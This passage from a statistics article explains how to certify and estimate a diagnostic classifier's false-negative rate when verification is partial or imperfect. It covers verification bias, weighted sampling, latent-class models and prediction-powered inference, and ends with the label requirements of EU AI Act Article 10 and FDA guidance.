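| 11 | about 360 | 80% | over 99% |

A small test therefore fails many good classifiers. Suppose a team sets its threshold at the lowest score of 59 verified positives, which gives 95% confidence that the FNR is at most 5%, and then runs the zero-miss test on 59 new verified positives. The lowest of the 118 scores is equally likely to be in either group, so the classifier will fail half the time, and a failure is only weak evidence that its FNR is above the limit.

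The team must also choose the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 59 positives, extends the test to 93 after a miss, and extends it to 124 after another, a classifier with an FNR of exactly 5% would pass at one of these three stages about 9% of the time, nearly double the stated risk.

### Finding the missed cases

Verifying only the recorded positives is not enough. In the running example, where radiologists overlook half of the positives who score under 1, biopsies would confirm every recorded positive, but the measured FNR would be 5.0% instead of the true 9.2%.

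The missing positives are among the people with a negative record, and they are very rare in a screening population. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The classifier flags 1,000 people, including 90 who are ill, so its FNR is 10%. The other 10 are among the 9,000 people it did not flag. If the clinic checks 500 of these 9,000 at random, it will find 0.56 missed cases on average, and 56% of the time it will find none. Finding none is consistent with up to about 52 missed cases, or an FNR as high as 37%.

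Certifying a better classifier takes far more checks. Suppose it also flags 1,000 people but catches 98 of the 100 cases. To show that the FNR is within 5%, the clinic must rule out six or more missed cases, which means checking about 3,500 random unflagged people and finding no cases. Because the classifier missed two, it would pass only 37% of the time. The clinic could instead verify people drawn at random from everyone screened, but it would need about 5,900 people to get 59 positives.

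### Verification bias

Clinics usually verify the people they flag, since a biopsy is hard to justify for anyone else. If they verify nobody else, the classifier caught every verified positive, so its FNR appears to be zero. Checking a few unflagged people reduces this verification bias but does not remove it. In the example with 10 missed cases, if the clinic verifies all 1,000 flagged people and finds one ill person among 500 unflagged ones, the FNR among verified cases is 1/91, or 1.1%.

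Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each verified group up to its full size:

missed = (number unflagged) × (share ill among verified unflagged people)

caught = (number flagged) × (share ill among verified flagged people)

FNR = missed/(missed + caught).

Each ill person found among the 500 now represents 18 missed cases, so finding one gives an estimated FNR of 18/108, or 17%. Finding none gives 0%, and finding two gives 29%. The estimated number of missed cases is right on average, but no single sample of this size can give the true figure of 10.

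The correction assumes that, among people with the same classifier result, whether someone is verified doesn't depend on whether they are ill. It can also allow for other recorded features, such as age, by scaling up each age group separately. If doctors tend to check unflagged people who have symptoms, ill people are overrepresented among those checked, and the corrected FNR is too high. A corrected FNR that is too low is more dangerous, and this can happen because doctors can biopsy only what someone can see, so the faintest tumours may never be verified.

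Choosing the unflagged people at random satisfies the assumption, as long as those chosen take part. Another option is to follow everyone, flagged or not, through a cancer registry, but this takes years, and the registry will also include cancers that began after the screen.

### Checking borderline cases more often

Missed cases are probably more common just below the threshold than far below it, so a clinic can check people just below it at a higher rate. To keep the estimate unbiased, the clinic weights each ill person it finds by one over that person's probability of selection. The weighted total, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, is an unbiased estimate of the number of missed cases. The resulting estimate of the FNR is only approximately unbiased because the FNR is a ratio.

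Suppose 8 of the 10 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged people with the highest scores and 2 are among the other 8,000. The table compares three ways to allocate 500 checks. The last column gives a 95% upper bound on the number of missed cases when the checks find none, with no assumption about where those cases are.

| Borderline and other people checked | Average finds | Standard deviation of the estimated number missed | Upper bound after no finds |
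|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random from all 9,000 | 0.56 | 13.0 | 52 |
| 200 and 300 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 78 |
| 400 and 100 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 238 |

Moderate weighting noticeably improves the estimate. Heavy weighting finds the most cases, but the estimate is no more precise than with plain random checks, because each ill person found in the lower group counts as 80. If the clinic never checked the lower group, the estimate would leave out all the missed cases in that group.

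Any weighting makes the assumption-free bound (last column) worse, since all the missed cases might be in the group that the clinic checks least. Weighted sampling is therefore useful for estimating the FNR and comparing classifiers, but uniform sampling is better for a certificate that assumes nothing about the scores.

### When the verifier is also wrong

Verifiers also make mistakes, and when a disease is rare, false positives are the more visible problem. In the clinic with 10 missed cases, suppose a verifier detects every ill person but also calls 1% of healthy people ill, whatever their score. If it checks everyone, it reports 199 positives, of whom 99 are healthy. The classifier left about 90 of those 99 unflagged, so it seems to have missed 100 of 199 positives, an FNR of 50% instead of 10%. This error is on the safe side because it overstates the FNR, and a more definitive test on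 all 199 would remove it. Retesting only the 100 apparent misses would make the FNR too low, because false positives among the flagged cases would still count as correct detections.

Cases that the verifier misses are harder to deal with because their effect depends on which cases they are. Suppose there are 1,000 ill people, the classifier misses 100 of them, and the verifier has no false positives.

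| Ill people the verifier misses | Verified positives | Missed by the classifier | Apparent FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 100 at random | 900 | 90 | 10.0% |
| 100, including 60 that the classifier also misses | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 100, all of whom the classifier catches | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |

If the model and the test labels miss the same faint cases, the apparent false-negative rate (FNR) is too low. In this example, it falls within the 5% limit even though the true rate does not. A larger test set with the same labeling errors would increase the chance of wrongly certifying that the model meets the limit.

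The mammogram data of Quinn and colleagues show how large this effect can be. If the second reader served as the verifier, the first reader would appear to miss 80 of 767 cancers, or 10%. Follow-up showed that the first reader failed to recall 42% of the women with cancer. The figure is still 17% if we exclude as many of the cancers missed by both readers as the next screening round could account for.

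### Latent-class models

A latent-class model treats the true state of each person as unknown and estimates the error rates of all the sources together, including the classifier. Its usual assumption is conditional independence: among ill people, whether one source errs has no bearing on whether another does, and the same holds among healthy people. For three sources with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃ and specificities c₁, c₂ and c₃, the probability that all three give a positive result is

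π·s₁·s₂·s₃ + (1 − π)·(1 − c₁)·(1 − c₂)·(1 − c₃),

where π is the share of ill people. There is a similar formula for every other combination of results, and the model looks for the values that best fit the observed counts.

Two sources are too few because they produce four combinations whose shares must add up to one, which gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three sources give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two sources can also be enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different disease rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Each source must then have the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful if one population has more early disease.

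Neither design leaves any degrees of freedom for testing conditional independence. More sources would allow a test, but a good fit still would not prove that the model separates ill people from healthy ones. Suppose that 10% of ill people are labelled healthy by all three sources, and that the sources err independently on everyone else. The model will fit perfectly if it counts those people as healthy. If the classifier misses all of them and 5% of the other ill people, the model's estimate of the FNR will be 5.0%, but the true FNR is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

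Some models allow for correlated errors, for example by giving each case its own difficulty, as Gommers and colleagues did for pairs of radiologists. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that models that assume different kinds of correlation can fit the same data about equally well but give different error rates. As with relabelling, choosing sources that fail for different reasons is safer.

If the verifier has no false positives, the earlier worst-case bound applies without assuming independence. When the verifier misses 10% of ill people and the apparent FNR is 4.4%, as in the table of verifier errors, the bound is 14%, while the true FNR is 10%.

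### Prediction-powered inference

Verified labels are expensive, but a clinic may have cheap labels for everyone, perhaps from a second AI system. Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine the two. The method computes an estimate from the cheap labels, then uses a random verified sample to correct it for the cheap labels' average error.

For the number of missed cases among N unflagged people, n of whom the clinic verifies at random, the estimate is

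λF + (N/n) × Σ (y − λf).

F is the number of unflagged people with a positive cheap label, and the sum runs over the verified people. For each of them, y is 1 if the person is ill and f is 1 if the cheap label is positive. The original method uses λ = 1, and a later version chooses λ to reduce the variance. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however bad the cheap labels are, as long as the verified labels are right. If the cheap labels miss the same faint tumours as the classifier, the estimate becomes less precise but not too low on average, whereas a latent-class model's estimate does become too low.

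Suppose the cheap labels flag 8 of the 10 missed cases in the example, along with 12 healthy people, and the clinic can again afford 500 checks.

| Use of the cheap labels | Standard deviation of the estimated number missed |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 13.0 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 | 15.4 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with λ = 0.4 | 10.8 |
| Verify all 20 people with a positive cheap label, and 480 others at random | 6.0 |

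With λ = 1, the cheap labels make the estimate worse, because they contain 14 errors and there are only 10 missed cases to count. The best λ, 0.4, reduces the variance by 32%, which is the squared correlation between the cheap and the true labels. Using the cheap labels to decide whom to verify works much better, and seems the more sensible use of them when the condition is rare.

The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable here because their bell-curve approximation needs more than a handful of cases. In 28% of samples, none of the 500 verified people would be ill or have a positive cheap label. With λ fixed at 0.4, the estimate would then be 8 missed cases with a standard error of zero, so the interval would contain only that incorrect value.

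The method works better when missed cases are common. In the audit of GPT-4o-mini's safety labels described earlier, 13 of 100 responses labelled safe were unsafe. At that rate, checking 500 such responses would find about 65 missed cases, enough for the approximation to work well.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The Commission's summary of the article omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound absolute. Recital 67, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, explicitly applies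 this standard to labels.

Article 10 also requires suitable practices for managing data, several of which are relevant to label errors. These practices must cover annotation, labelling and the developers' assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For a cancer screen, those assumptions would include whether "positive" means any cancer or only one that a reader could see. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Positives missing from the records are arguably such a gap. The article does not set a maximum share of wrong labels, an error limit or a confidence level. A label audit and a test on verified positives would be reasonable evidence of compliance, but the article does not require either.

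These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product regulated under Annex I, or are such a product themselves.

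The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* notes that medical devices fall under Annex I, so the later date applies to most diagnostic classifiers. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter for national screening programmes.

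The requirements for medical devices may still change. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit Article 10 and other duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of medical-device law could take these products out of the AI Act's regime. Its members have a commercial interest in testing.

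There is also little official detail on how to comply. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalizing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even when final, FDA guidance consists of recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

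The draft is more specific about labels than Article 10. It asks manufacturers to describe how people annotated the data and what reference standard they used, meaning the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* says this applies to both training and test data. The list in Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* also includes the independence of the data and how well they represent patients. With a description of the reference standard, a reviewer could ask whether the standard can detect the faint cases and whether the manufacturer applied it to people the classifier did not flag.

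FDA guidance from 2007 recommends that diagnostic test studies report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity when they compare a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard. It also advises against retesting only the cases where the two disagree and then recalculating the results. In the mammogram example, the first reader's positive agreement with the second would be 90%, which is correct as a measure of agreement but shouldn't be read as a 10% FNR.

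A certificate from verified positives covers one fixed classifier, but manufacturers update their products. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes to AI devices that manufacturers plan in advance. If such a change retrains the model or raises the threshold, the old certificate no longer applies. The team can score the same verified positives again unless it used their results to design the update. In that case, the positives are no longer independent of the new classifier, and the team needs fresh ones. The old certificate still applies if the team only lowers the threshold, because that cannot increase the FNR.
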